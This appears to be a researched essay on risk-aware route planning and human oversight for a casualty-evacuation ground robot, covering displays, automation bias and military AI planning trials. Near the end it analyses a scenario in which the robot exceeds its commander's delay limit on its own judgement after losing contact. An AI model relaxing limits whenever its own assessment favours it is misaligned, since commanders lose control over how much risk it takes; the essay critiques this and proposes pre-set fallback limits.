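Which routes remain as options depends on the measures the software compares. If it compares time, loss to the enemy and breakdowns, none of the three routes dominates another. If it compares only the chance that the vehicle arrives and the chance that the casualty lives, the wooded route dominates the concealed one, with a 70.5% chance of arrival against 65.1% and a 58.4% chance of survival against 47.6%. The concealed route remains an option in the first comparison because of its low exposure, but the second comparison already takes that exposure into account. Under the second comparison, the concealed route would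 be worth keeping only if it protected someone else, such as the rest of the unit.

With thousands of possible routes, finding all the undominated ones can take too long. Soares and Grilo tried an established algorithm for finding them on a map of their training area, and it was too slow for use in an operation. ARGUS instead returns one route at a time, using whichever of its three modes the commander picks.

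A planner that tries many weights can still miss good options. If the wooded route's exposure were 0.30 instead of 0.26, it would still be faster than the concealed route and less exposed than the open one, but no weighting of time and exposure would select it. It beats the open route only if avoiding one unit of exposure is worth more than 250 minutes, and at any such weight the concealed route beats both. A planner that looks for the least exposed route that takes no more than 45 minutes would select it.

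### When one hazard leads to another

The calculations so far treat enemy action and breakdowns as independent, although they often have a common cause or lead to each other. The formula of Xiao and colleagues partly accounts for this by letting the risk at each step depend on everything that happened before it. For example, a robot that has crossed a muddy stretch is more likely to get stuck in the next one because mud has built up on its wheels or tracks. But the formula still assumes that the different hazards at any one step are independent, given the robot's history.

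This realism makes planning harder. *Robot Risk-Awareness by Formal Risk Reasoning and Planning* (2019) describes a planner that uses the same formula and was tested on a tethered drone. The planner finds the safest path when the risk depends only on the robot's position and its last few moves, but may miss it when the risk depends on the whole journey.

Delay is the most obvious common cause, since a slow trip increases exposure, wear and the danger from the wound, but it makes little difference in the worked example. Calculating all the hazards separately for each of the three possible durations (40, 55 and 95 minutes) gives the casualty a 58.8% chance on the wooded route. Averaging each hazard over the durations first and then multiplying gives 58.6%. The first figure is correct, and it is slightly higher because the bad outcomes tend to fall on the same slow trips, where two of them together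 still count as one failed trip.

Weather can have a larger effect. Suppose rain doubles the breakdown rates but halves the hazard rates because small drones fly badly in it. The chance of arriving becomes 78.7% on the open route, 73.3% on the wooded one and 51.4% on the concealed one, so the wooded route no longer has the highest chance.

Dependence also limits how much a second vehicle helps. *Collaborative Threat-Aware Autonomy (CTAA)* (2026) gives the chance that at least one of *N* vehicles succeeds as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, where *p* is each vehicle's chance of success and their outcomes are roughly independent. If two UGVs carry blood to the surgeons along the wooded route, and each has a 70.5% chance of arriving, the formula gives a 91.3% chance that at least one arrives. But suppose there is an even chance that the enemy is watching the track, and each UGV arrives 50% of the time if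 so and 91% of the time if not. Each still has a 70.5% chance, but the chance that at least one arrives falls to 87.1%. The paper points out that the enemy's choice of target can also help, as when a decoy draws fire away from the vehicle that matters. A casualty can travel in only one UGV, but a second could act as a decoy for it.

The worked example's most important assumption is that a breakdown always kills the casualty. In reality another vehicle might come, but until it does the UGV is a stationary target. Xiao and colleagues describe a robot in a similar position during the search of a collapsed Utah mine in 2007. Its tether caught on the mesh of the mine's roof. The crew freed it, but the tether later broke in the eroding borehole and they lost the robot.

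Suppose the UGV breaks down halfway, under the trees if it took the wooded route, and a second UGV always arrives an hour later. Suppose also that a stopped vehicle faces the same hazard rate as a moving one. After a breakdown on the open route, the casualty's chance of surviving the whole journey would be 57% if the enemy left the stopped vehicle alone, but it is 28% if the stopped vehicle faces the open-ground hazard rate. On each of the other two routes, the chance is 43% with the danger from the enemy included.

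Counting these rescues raises the casualty's overall chance to about 60% on the open route, 62% on the wooded one and 58% on the concealed one. The wooded route is now the best on the casualty's chance alone, and the concealed route trails the open one by only about two percentage points instead of 12. If the second UGV gets through only half the time, the open and wooded routes are almost equal at 60%. The commander's choice may therefore depend on whether the unit has another vehicle to send.

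## Presenting the options so that the commander weighs them

The commander in the evacuation story has a bleeding soldier and perhaps a minute to choose a route. The three options are based on dozens of estimates, too many to read in that time. The console's designers therefore decide in advance what the commander will see, and their decisions can change which route the commander picks.

### What goes on the screen

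The fictional console shows measures such as time and detection separately, but Hepworth and colleagues don't list the two things the choice mostly depends on, the casualty's chance of survival and the danger to the other soldiers. The commander would have to guess how much harm 15 more minutes would do to a bleeding soldier, then weigh that against a lower chance of detection. In the worked example, the two effects nearly cancel out, but nobody could tell that from the separate figures. A better display would show the outcomes for people first, with time, exposure and breakdowns underneath to explain them.

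Three options are few enough to compare, but the third can affect the choice between the other two. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, offered people a camera at about $170 or a better one at about $240, and half chose each. When another group could also choose a $470 model, 57% took the middle camera and only 22% the cheapest. The wooded route falls between the other two on time, exposure and breakdowns, so a commander might favour it partly because the concealed route is on the list. One check is to ask whether the choice would be the same without the concealed route.

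The console also leaves out the option of waiting for darkness or for a second vehicle. Under the worked example's survival curve, the casualty would have a 22% chance of dying during an hour's wait. Waiting might still be worthwhile if the enemy were watching every route, but the commander can compare it with the routes only if the console shows it.

Hepworth and colleagues describe their routes as having the "highest", a "moderate" or a "low" risk of detection. People read such words very differently. In 1951, US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who worked on the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

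*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Those who were given probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions than those given them in words, and more interested in gathering further information. Some officials worry that numbers would make decision-makers overconfident, and numbers did increase overconfidence when participants had to estimate the probabilities themselves. On the UGV's console the software supplies the estimates, so the first result is more relevant.

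Numbers can still look more precise than they are. A screen that gives the casualty a 59.8% chance on the open route and 58.4% on the wooded one may lead the commander to pick the larger figure, although a small error in one input would reverse the order. Ranges show the uncertainty but can also mislead. If the danger on open ground could be half to double the estimate, the ranges for the casualty's chance on the two routes overlap, so the routes look much the same. But the same unknown moves both figures, and a table with a column for each possible level of danger makes that clear. (All figures are invented for illustration.)

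| Route | Open ground half as dangerous | As estimated | Twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 72% | 60% | 42% |
| Wooded | 62% | 58% | 52% |
| Concealed | 49% | 48% | 45% |

The commander can now see that the choice depends on how closely the enemy is watching the open ground. A soldier who has just come under fire there may have more information about that than the software has.

Uncertain travel times need a different display. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) tested several by having people decide when to leave for a bus. One of the best was a plot with a small number of dots, each standing for an equally likely arrival time. For the wooded route, 20 dots would show 16 trips of 40 minutes, three of 55 and one of 95. If the casualty has enough blood to last an hour, the commander can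 see at once that one trip in 20 would take too long.

### Colours and matrices

Soldiers already know a simpler display, the coloured risk matrix. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argues that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, because very different hazards share a cell. It can also give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

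The U.S. Air Force matrix described earlier can produce this second mistake. Suppose one fault destroys a $10 million aircraft once in 10 million flying hours, for an expected loss of $1 per hour. The matrix rates it medium, as improbable but catastrophic. Another fault causes $90,000 of damage nine times in 100,000 hours, for an expected loss of $8.10 per hour, yet the matrix rates it low, as occasional but negligible. The Air Force might reply that losing an aircraft is worse than its price suggests, and it may be right. But the matrix then contains a judgement about how much worse, which the colours alone don't show.

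Cox shows that a risk matrix does worst when the likelier hazards are also the milder ones. In his example, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, and the matrix divides each scale at 0.5. It rates a hazard low if both numbers are below 0.5 and medium if only one is above. Among hazards whose two numbers add up to 0.75, every one rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every one rated low. For example, a hazard with a probability of 0.40 and a severity of 0.35 has an expected loss of 0.14 and is rated low, while one with a probability of 0.15 and a severity of 0.60 has an expected loss of 0.09 and is rated medium. A commander would do better choosing between such hazards at random than by using the matrix. Evacuation routes often involve this kind of trade-off, such as a likely delay under the trees against a less likely but deadlier attack in the open.

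People usually defend matrices as quick and familiar. A sergeant can fill one in without a computer, and everyone up the chain of command understands the result. A matrix may also be good enough for deciding who has to approve a risk, since that needs only a few levels. It is a poor way to choose between routes because its levels are coarse. When software has calculated the casualty's chance on each route, turning the percentages into colours loses information.

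### A recommendation and the reasons behind it

Displays with cut-offs have another weakness, which *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) calls instability. If a light is green above 50% and red below it, the light flickers when the reading hovers around 50%. A recommended route can also switch back and forth, since two extra minutes on the open ground would be enough to reverse the ranking in the worked example. A commander who saw the advice change twice in a minute might reasonably stop looking at it.

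The standard remedy is *hysteresis*, in which the software changes its advice only after a larger shift. For example, it could keep recommending the open route until the wooded one was better by three percentage points. This makes the recommendation steadier, but it favours whichever route the software recommended first. When two routes are this close, it may be better to report that they are close and recommend neither.

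An experiment on road maintenance gives some evidence about whether a vehicle should recommend an option at all. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), in *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions*, asked people to decide each night whether to pay for salting the roads or risk a penalty for ice. Some saw only the forecast temperature. Others also saw the probability of freezing, a recommendation, or both. The probability improved decisions and increased trust in the forecast. The recommendation alone did not improve decisions, but the two together gave the best results. Iqbal and Kumar's simulated robots also did better with predictions than with recommendations alone, although software rather than a person used the information.

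The US Army Research Laboratory has studied which reasons a machine should display. Its model of *situation awareness-based agent transparency* (SAT), which Chen and colleagues published in 2014, has three levels. The first covers the machine's current goal and plan, the second covers the reasoning behind the plan, and the third covers the predicted outcome and its uncertainty. For the UGV, the three levels might be "take the wooded track", "drones over the open ground" and "45 minutes, but one trip in 20 takes 95".

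Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the model in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*. Thirty people directed a simulated group of uncrewed vehicles defending a base. For each event, the software offered a preferred plan and a backup, and sometimes the backup was better. When the display showed more levels of the model, participants were better at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice. They also trusted the software more, and their workload and response time did not increase. The experiment was small and the participants were not in danger, so the finding about response time may not carry over to a commander under fire.

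Before it starts a task, a robot can also report how likely it is to succeed. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) studied such reports in *"I'm Confident This Will End Poorly"*, an online experiment in which people supervised a robot crossing a grid and could let it drive itself or take over by remote control at any time. When the robot gave a self-assessment, people relied on it more in tasks it could do and less in tasks it couldn't, and the teams performed better. Participants' ratings of their trust rose only slightly, which suggests that the reports changed when people relied on the robot more than how much they trusted it overall.

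In 2024 the same three researchers published a method for updating the report during a mission. The robot compares what it observes with what its model predicted, and recalculates its chance of success when the two differ by more than a set amount. They tested the method in simulation and on a real robot. The method would suit a UGV that finds the track muddier than expected, but the self-assessment depends on the quality of the model. A UGV with no information about a new drone team would report high confidence in a route that the team had just made dangerous.

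### How planners have used machine-made options

Military planners have mostly tested software that generates whole plans, and have focused less on how it displays risk. An early example is *COA-GPT* (2024), an assistant built on versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. It reads a description of the mission, the terrain and the forces on each side, and proposes courses of action in seconds. The commander can correct a plan in ordinary language, and the software then simulates the revised plan and reports the results.

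*COA-GPT* tested its software's plans in the video game StarCraft II, on a map where 16 friendly units had to cross a river against 17 enemy units. The best version's average score was 3.4% below a human expert's. But the score added ten points for each enemy unit destroyed and subtracted ten for each friendly unit lost, and the software lost more friendly units than the expert or the older AI methods did. A commander who saw only the total would have missed the extra casualties. The software probably lost more units because it gave each one a single order at the start, while the expert kept giving orders throughout the game.

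The experiment does not show how well a commander would correct such plans. The human feedback was two instructions that the researchers had written in advance and applied to every plan. One was for both aircraft units to attack the enemy's aircraft. The plans improved, but the researchers already knew what was wrong with them when they wrote the instructions.

The US Air Force ran larger tests in 2025, called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). In the second, held in July and August, seven teams of programmers had two weeks to write software that matches weapons to targets. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that human staff produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. He added that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely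 viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes the software's accuracy as on par with people's. Both statements can be true if people also made many errors. The account also reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Two companies' programs each produced over 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If 30% of those had been invalid, an officer would have had to find 90 bad solutions for each problem. Checking all 300 at 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours.

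In the third DASH, in September 2025, teams from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan whole courses of action, such as protecting a drifting ship. Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own report, that people took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options were viable.

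The comparison favours the machine in several ways. The 97% belongs to the best of several tools, and Henley gives no figures for the rest. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave more details to Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants problems outside their normal training and put them under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of background, which people often forgot or misremembered under stress. The company behind the winning tool had reformatted all of these pages for its software, and a unit under fire would have nobody to do that. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

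Weather was also largely missing from the simulation. Organisers added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The known errors in the second DASH included choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, so the 97% may be weak evidence of whether the developers had fixed that problem.

Even so, a gap between 48% and 97% is hard to explain away completely. It suggests that software can already help overloaded staff find plans that would work on paper. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start.

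In May 2026 the Air Force connected several tools in an experiment called MASH. One program identified what was happening, another matched it with available forces, and a third generated courses of action. An air battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, and could complete five or six in that time with the software. Ohlund said analysis of the data was still under way. Errors can build up in such a chain. If each of three programs is right 97% of the time and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right 91% of the time. If each is right 90% of the time, that falls to 73%.

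A small test at the US Army's staff college points to a different kind of error. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) compared 14 students working as usual with two who used AI agents. Both teams analysed a mission, the step before planning courses of action. The larger team took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. The article rates the AI-assisted briefing as 60% equivalent to the larger team's, or 90% without the slides that needed maps and diagrams.

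The AI-assisted briefing had no risk assessments because the students had left them out of their instructions to the agents. The organisers could find this gap because they had a second briefing to compare it with. A commander with only one briefing, written clearly and in the correct military language, might not notice a missing section. A fixed template with a blank space for each risk would make such omissions easier to spot.

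| Experiment | People without the software | With the software | Were the results workable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-2 (2025) | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | On par with people, but not all viable |
| DASH-3 (2025) | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% for people, 97% for the best tool |
| Staff college (2026) | 14 students, about 5 hours | 2 students, 2 hours | 60% equivalent, no risk assessments |
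| MASH (May 2026) | One tasking in 50–60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | Analysis under way |

Larger headquarters have begun to use similar software through a project called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reported in March that Scale AI had won a contract for a prototype, and that the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe would receive it first. By June the Indo-Pacific command was about to try it in its annual exercise against a simulated enemy, according to Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). In *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, Scale AI, which sells the software, advertises a 36% reduction in planning time but gives no figure for how many of the resulting plans would work.

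All of these projects measured speed, and some measured whether a plan was viable. None of the published results shows whether the tools stated the risks of each plan correctly, or whether commanders chose better among them. The Air Force may be moving towards testing how well commanders choose. Its report on a later DASH, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, quotes Ohlund as saying that the experiments now present ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, where people have to weigh trade-offs.

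### Deciding or merely approving

Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the DASH experiments, told SIGNAL Media that "we always will have the human as the final decision-maker". He also said that there are many decisions available and that they arrive faster and faster. The commander in the evacuation story decides by comparing the routes and adding conditions to the order. A commander who only glanced at the screen and pressed "approve" would have the same formal authority. A later section discusses the consequences for responsibility.

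*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking it enough. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) demonstrated it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, using a simple flight simulator. Some participants had a computer aid that was usually right, and others had only their instruments, which were always right. When the aid failed to alert its users to events, they missed more of them than the participants without it did. They also followed the aid's wrong instructions even when the instruments contradicted them.

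The best-known military example is from Iraq in 2003, when US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, roughly as long as the commander in the evacuation story might have. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators had learned in training to trust its software.

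Automation bias seems to depend on how much people know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who had to identify aircraft with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public, and officers with years of training in identifying aircraft might behave differently. But if the result does apply to officers, a short introductory course could lead those with little experience of AI to rely on it too much.

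Time pressure can lead people to ignore software's advice or to accept it without understanding it. Larwood and colleagues analyse an imaginary air traffic controller who might do either after the software recommends a few landing sequences that take too long to understand. They based the scenario partly on an incident in December 2023, when a busy controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after it had declared a fuel emergency. Good advice might have helped that controller, but only if the controller could understand it quickly.

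The order of the options may also matter. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a rigged wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. The median answer was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 when it stopped at 65. This effect, called *anchoring*, occurred even though the number was obviously irrelevant. The first route on a console is relevant, so its influence could be stronger. If the software always lists the fastest route first, commanders may judge the others by how much longer they take. Listing the best-concealed route first might lead them to think about how much danger the others add.

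It would be a mistake, however, to treat every approval as a failure. If 97% of a tool's plans are workable and only 48% of the officer's own are, accepting all of the tool's plans gives better results than planning alone. Checking can even make things worse. Suppose an officer catches half of the bad plans, wrongly rejects 10% of the good ones, and replaces every rejected plan with one that works 48% of the time. With the 97% tool, the share of workable plans falls to about 93%. With a tool that is right only 70% of the time, the same checking raises the share to about 74%. (The officer's error rates are invented.)

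Officers therefore need to know how reliable the tool is in conditions like their own, and where it usually makes errors. A tool that is right 97% of the time also gives its users little practice at catching errors, since on average only one plan in 33 is bad. The commander's time might be better spent on what the software cannot know, such as whether a drone team has just moved or how much another soldier's life should count against the casualty's. Counting workable plans would not reveal that the software had weighed those lives wrongly.

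### When only the machine is at risk

Commanders may also take more risks when they can send a machine. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) notes a growing consensus among researchers that drones make leaders readier to start operations, because no crew is at risk. But in its wargames with national security professionals, players who had lost a drone retaliated less forcefully than players who had lost a crewed aircraft. Both effects may also apply to a small unit with a UGV, but the evidence is only indirect because the findings concern aircraft and international crises.

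It is often sensible to take more risk with a machine than with people. In the worked example, the chance of loss to the enemy on the open route is 30.2%. If four stretcher-bearers faced the same chance of an attack that killed them all, the expected number of deaths would be 1.2, which few commanders would accept to fetch one casualty. With an empty UGV, only equipment is at risk. Ukrainian forces lost six robots before a seventh brought back a trapped soldier, and they could hardly have sent six crews instead.

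An officer who has sent dozens of empty UGVs through areas with a 30% chance of loss may stop worrying about that figure, even for the return journey, when there is a casualty on board. Once the medic loads the casualty, the console could help by changing its label from "UGV lost" to "UGV lost with casualty". No one seems to have tested this in an experiment, but it would be easy to try.

### Remedies

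Several methods reduce automation bias in experiments, though mostly outside the armed forces. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to make their own choice first, while others had to wait for the advice or ask for it. All these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the advice with an explanation. Participants liked the most effective designs least. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, so it might be smaller for a tired commander.

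Asking for a human judgement first also has a drawback. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. People who answer first anchor less on the machine's answer, but they may anchor on their own instead. It may be safer for a commander to start by stating priorities than by picking a route. Priorities such as "no more than an hour, and don't draw fire onto the unit" leave both the open ground and the wood available.

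Accountability can also help. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), a follow-up to Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's flight-simulator study, found that participants made fewer errors of automation bias when told they would have to justify either their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Armed forces already hold commanders to account, but after a bad outcome investigators tend to ask about the outcome. The experiment suggests that it also matters whether commanders expect to explain how they decided.

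Larwood and colleagues propose monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance. A commander who approved the first option 40 times in a row, each time within five seconds, would be worth talking to. They haven't tested the idea, and a high acceptance rate could mean either that the commander isn't weighing the options or that the software is good. Mixing a few deliberately flawed options into training exercises would distinguish the two, since an attentive commander would reject them.

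The simplest remedy is human checking. The Small Wars Journal article acknowledges that officers could accept polished AI products uncritically and lose their own skills, but argues that human validation and training in how to instruct the software "directly mitigate these risks". The staff-college test did not measure whether they do. Automation bias is itself a failure of checking, so requiring someone to check offers little protection unless something makes the checking effective.

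Most of these remedies take time, and delay in an evacuation can be fatal, but a short pause adds little risk. Under the worked example's survival curve, waiting 30 seconds lowers the casualty's overall chance of survival by about 0.1 percentage points, while choosing wrongly between the open and wooded routes can lower it by about 10 points. The pause is therefore worthwhile if it prevents the wrong choice slightly more than once in a hundred times.

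## Setting the limits within which the machine manages risk by itself

Once the commander has chosen the wooded route, the UGV manages the risk by itself within the order's two reporting limits, a limit on exposure to detection and a 5% limit on extra travel time.

Hepworth and colleagues then introduce two problems for the UGV. The weather has been dry, so the UGV raises more dust than expected and is easier to see. It slows down, adding 2–3% to the travel time, and sends the commander a short explanation. The commander agrees. Deeper in the wood, a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour adds 7%. The UGV reports this, along with the increased risk of mechanical trouble and the fact that the casualty is stable. Almost at once it receives a warning that the message did not get through. It sends a second message saying that it is in a communications dead zone and is starting the detour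 immediately. The commander receives the news when the UGV is partway round, and replies "Detour approved".

Hepworth and colleagues present this as good mission command, since a sensible human subordinate would have done the same. The good outcome is weak support for that view, because they wrote the scenario. If the detour had led past a drone team that only the commander knew about, the same decision would have looked reckless. A fairer test is whether going ahead was the best choice given the information the UGV had.

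### The cost of the detour and of asking first

The UGV's detour added 3.15 minutes (7%) to the 45-minute route, which exceeded the 5% limit of 2.25 minutes by 54 seconds. In the worked example, whose figures are all invented, each extra minute under the trees adds a risk of 0.004 from enemy action, 0.002 from breakdowns and about 0.0042 from the wound. The detour therefore multiplies the casualty's chance of survival by exp(−3.15 × 0.0102), or about 0.97, reducing it from 58.4% to 56.6%.

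Suppose the UGV had stopped for five minutes to wait for an answer. A stationary vehicle is unlikely to break down, but the enemy can still find it and the casualty is still bleeding. The wait would have lowered the chance by about another 4% (5 × 0.0082 = 0.041), to 54.3%, a larger reduction than the detour caused.

Waiting could still be worthwhile if the commander's answer was likely to change the decision. For example, the commander might know of a danger on the detour that would reduce the casualty's chance of survival by a quarter, and how to avoid it. Waiting for that information would be worthwhile only if the probability of such a danger were above about 16%. Driving on while trying to reach the commander by radio is usually better, because the commander can still call the UGV back during the first part of the detour.

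Turning back would have been much worse. Suppose the tree lies 25 minutes into the trip, after 10 minutes in the open and 15 under the trees. From there, the detour gives the casualty a 79% chance of reaching surgery alive. Returning to the unit and starting again on the open route gives 43%, and would be better only if the detour took more than about an hour. At the edge of the wood, 10 minutes into the trip, a detour of about 34 minutes would justify turning back. A standing instruction to return whenever the link fails might suit an empty scout vehicle, but a casualty who was most of the way to hospital could die because of it.

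### What the order leaves open

Read literally, the 5% limit covers only delays from leaving the planned route. The dust slowed the UGV *on* the planned route, so that delay would not count, however long it lasted. Hepworth and colleagues evidently do count it, since they describe the 2–3% delay as within the UGV's limit.

The commander also didn't specify whether the limit applies to the total delay or to each delay separately. If it applies to the total, the dust and the tree together delay the UGV by 9–10%, or 4 to 4.5 minutes, which is about twice the limit. If it applies to each delay, the UGV could make five detours of 4% each and arrive nine minutes late without having to report, which would reduce the casualty's chance of survival by almost 9%.

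Office software has made this kind of mistake. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes assistant programs that rescheduled meetings for a research group in California. One program delayed a meeting by five minutes almost 50 times. It was applying a rule it had learned correctly, and no single delay was serious.

Travel time is also only a rough measure of the harm. A 3.15-minute detour would reduce the casualty's chance by 3% under the trees, but by 5.6% across open ground. If the UGV replaced five minutes under the trees with four in the open, it would arrive earlier and stay within the time limit, but the casualty's chance would be about 2% lower. The exposure limit is meant to catch such cases, but "nominal" doesn't specify a number. If it means a danger per minute no higher than under the trees, the UGV would have to report in its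 first minute, because the wooded route starts with open ground. If it means total exposure over the trip, the UGV could cross several clearings before reporting.

Another gap is whether the UGV had to ask or only to report. The commander said "notify me with a recommendation", which doesn't require waiting for a reply, so the UGV arguably obeyed the order as well as it could. Yet Hepworth and colleagues describe the UGV as seeking guidance and the detour as originally unapproved. (Whether approval halfway round amounts to accepting the risk is a separate question, for the discussion of responsibility.)

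The UGV also relaxed the limit by itself once the link failed, because the commander's intent was to save the casualty, stay hidden and avoid delay. This is the hardest part of the story to turn into a rule. If a machine may exceed a limit whenever it calculates that the intent requires it, the limit holds only when the machine's own assessment supports it. The commander can avoid this by setting a second, wider limit in advance for use when there is no link, so that the UGV can still act but the commander decides how much risk it may take.

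An order that settled these points might look like this (the answers are examples and would vary with the mission).

| Question | The order in the story | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| What does the limit measure? | Extra travel time and "nominal" exposure | Total travel time, and total exposure of no more than 0.30 |
| Do delays add up? | Not specified | Yes, from departure, whatever the cause |
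| Must the UGV report or ask? | Notify, with a recommendation | Report above 5%, ask above 10% |
| What if there is no link? | Not specified | Keep driving and keep trying, up to 20% |
| When should it stop or return? | Not specified | Return only if that gives the casualty a better chance, and stop only to hide |
| Who may change the limits? | Presumably the commander | The commander or a named deputy |

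The deputy matters because, as Hepworth and colleagues note elsewhere, a team leader may die in the fighting. Without a deputy, the UGV could have no one to answer its requests for the rest of the trip.

### When nobody answers

In the story, the UGV gains authority when it loses contact. US policy on weapons has done the opposite. Under an earlier version of the Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, if communications failed, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles could not select and attack targets that an authorised operator had not already chosen. The version in force from January 2023, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, or else end the attack or get further input from an operator. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered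 an update within 90 days, so the wording may since have changed.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to. Doing less is a reasonable default for a weapon, because a weapon that stops attacking usually does no further harm. But an evacuation vehicle has no harmless default, because the casualty may die while it waits.

Scerri and colleagues worked out how long a machine should wait for a person. They write "ask the human, wait five minutes, then decide" as H(5)A, and give each such strategy an expected value. If the quality of each decision doesn't change with time, the value of waiting up to time *T* is:

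value = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) [*Q*_H − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + (1 − *P*(*T*)) [*Q*_A − *W*(*T*)]

*p*(*t*) describes when the human is likely to reply, and *P*(*T*) is the chance of a reply by time *T*. *Q*_H and *Q*_A are the expected qualities of the human's and the machine's decisions, and *W* is the loss caused by the delay. The integral covers cases where a reply arrives in time, and the last term covers those where the machine has to decide.

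Suppose there is an even chance that the UGV's link works, and that if it does, the commander has a 30% chance of replying in any given minute. Suppose also that a reply improves the casualty's chance by 10% on average. The first minute of waiting then adds an average of 0.5 × 0.3 × 10% = 1.5% to the casualty's chance, while the delay takes away 0.8%, so the UGV should wait. But each minute without a reply makes it more likely that the link is dead. A fourth minute would add slightly less than it takes away, so the UGV should drive on after three. In the story, the UGV was right to leave at once because it received a warning that its message had failed, which makes a quick reply very unlikely.

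The researchers found that a time limit can cause trouble too. Their first programs waited indefinitely for their users to respond, while colleagues sat in a meeting room. The team then told the programs to act alone after five minutes, and one of them wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. The later version planned several steps ahead and could gain time with little disruption, for instance by postponing a meeting instead of cancelling it. A UGV could similarly drive to thicker cover, or to higher ground where the radio might work. Users also wanted to forbid certain actions, so the researchers added constraints for this.

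If both sides know the dead zones in advance, they can agree when to talk next. *Communication-Constrained Multi-Robot Exploration With Adaptive Communication Windows* (2026) describes robots that explore out of contact but must reach a place with a connection by an agreed time. Each robot plans the most useful route that fits the time left. If it can't arrive in time, the planner allows some slack. The planner may also schedule an early arrival, because a route that uses every second is unlikely to remain the best as the robot discovers more of the map. With such an agreement, a commander would not need to worry about silence in the wood before the agreed time, but silence after it would suggest that something had gone wrong.

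### Fixed thresholds

A fixed threshold like the 5% limit is easy to say over a radio and to check afterwards, but the number is hard to choose. In the earlier example with uncertain delays, the wooded route takes 40, 55 or 95 minutes, with a mean of 45. A 5% limit allows 47.25 minutes, so one trip in five would exceed it. The same trips would exceed a 20% limit. Only the 95-minute trips would exceed a 25% limit, and none would exceed a limit of 115%.

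On a real track with many small delays, a very tight limit would be worse. A limit of 1% is 27 seconds, which a UGV could lose by carefully crossing one muddy dip. A commander in a firefight who received a message for every dip would probably stop reading them and miss the one about the fallen tree. If the UGV also had to wait for permission each time, the casualty would lose about 8% of their chance over ten one-minute waits. The limit should be set roughly where the commander's answer could start to make a difference.

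Thresholds on exposure also rely on the UGV's own estimate, so if its sensors miss a drone, the estimate stays low and the UGV never reports. *Untying the OODA Loop* (White, 2026) warns that predictive software can be deceived and can miss rare surprises. It recommends that commanders set confidence thresholds and automatic circuit-breakers before the fighting starts. A limit on travel time is a crude circuit-breaker, but an enemy would find it hard to fool because it relies only on a clock.

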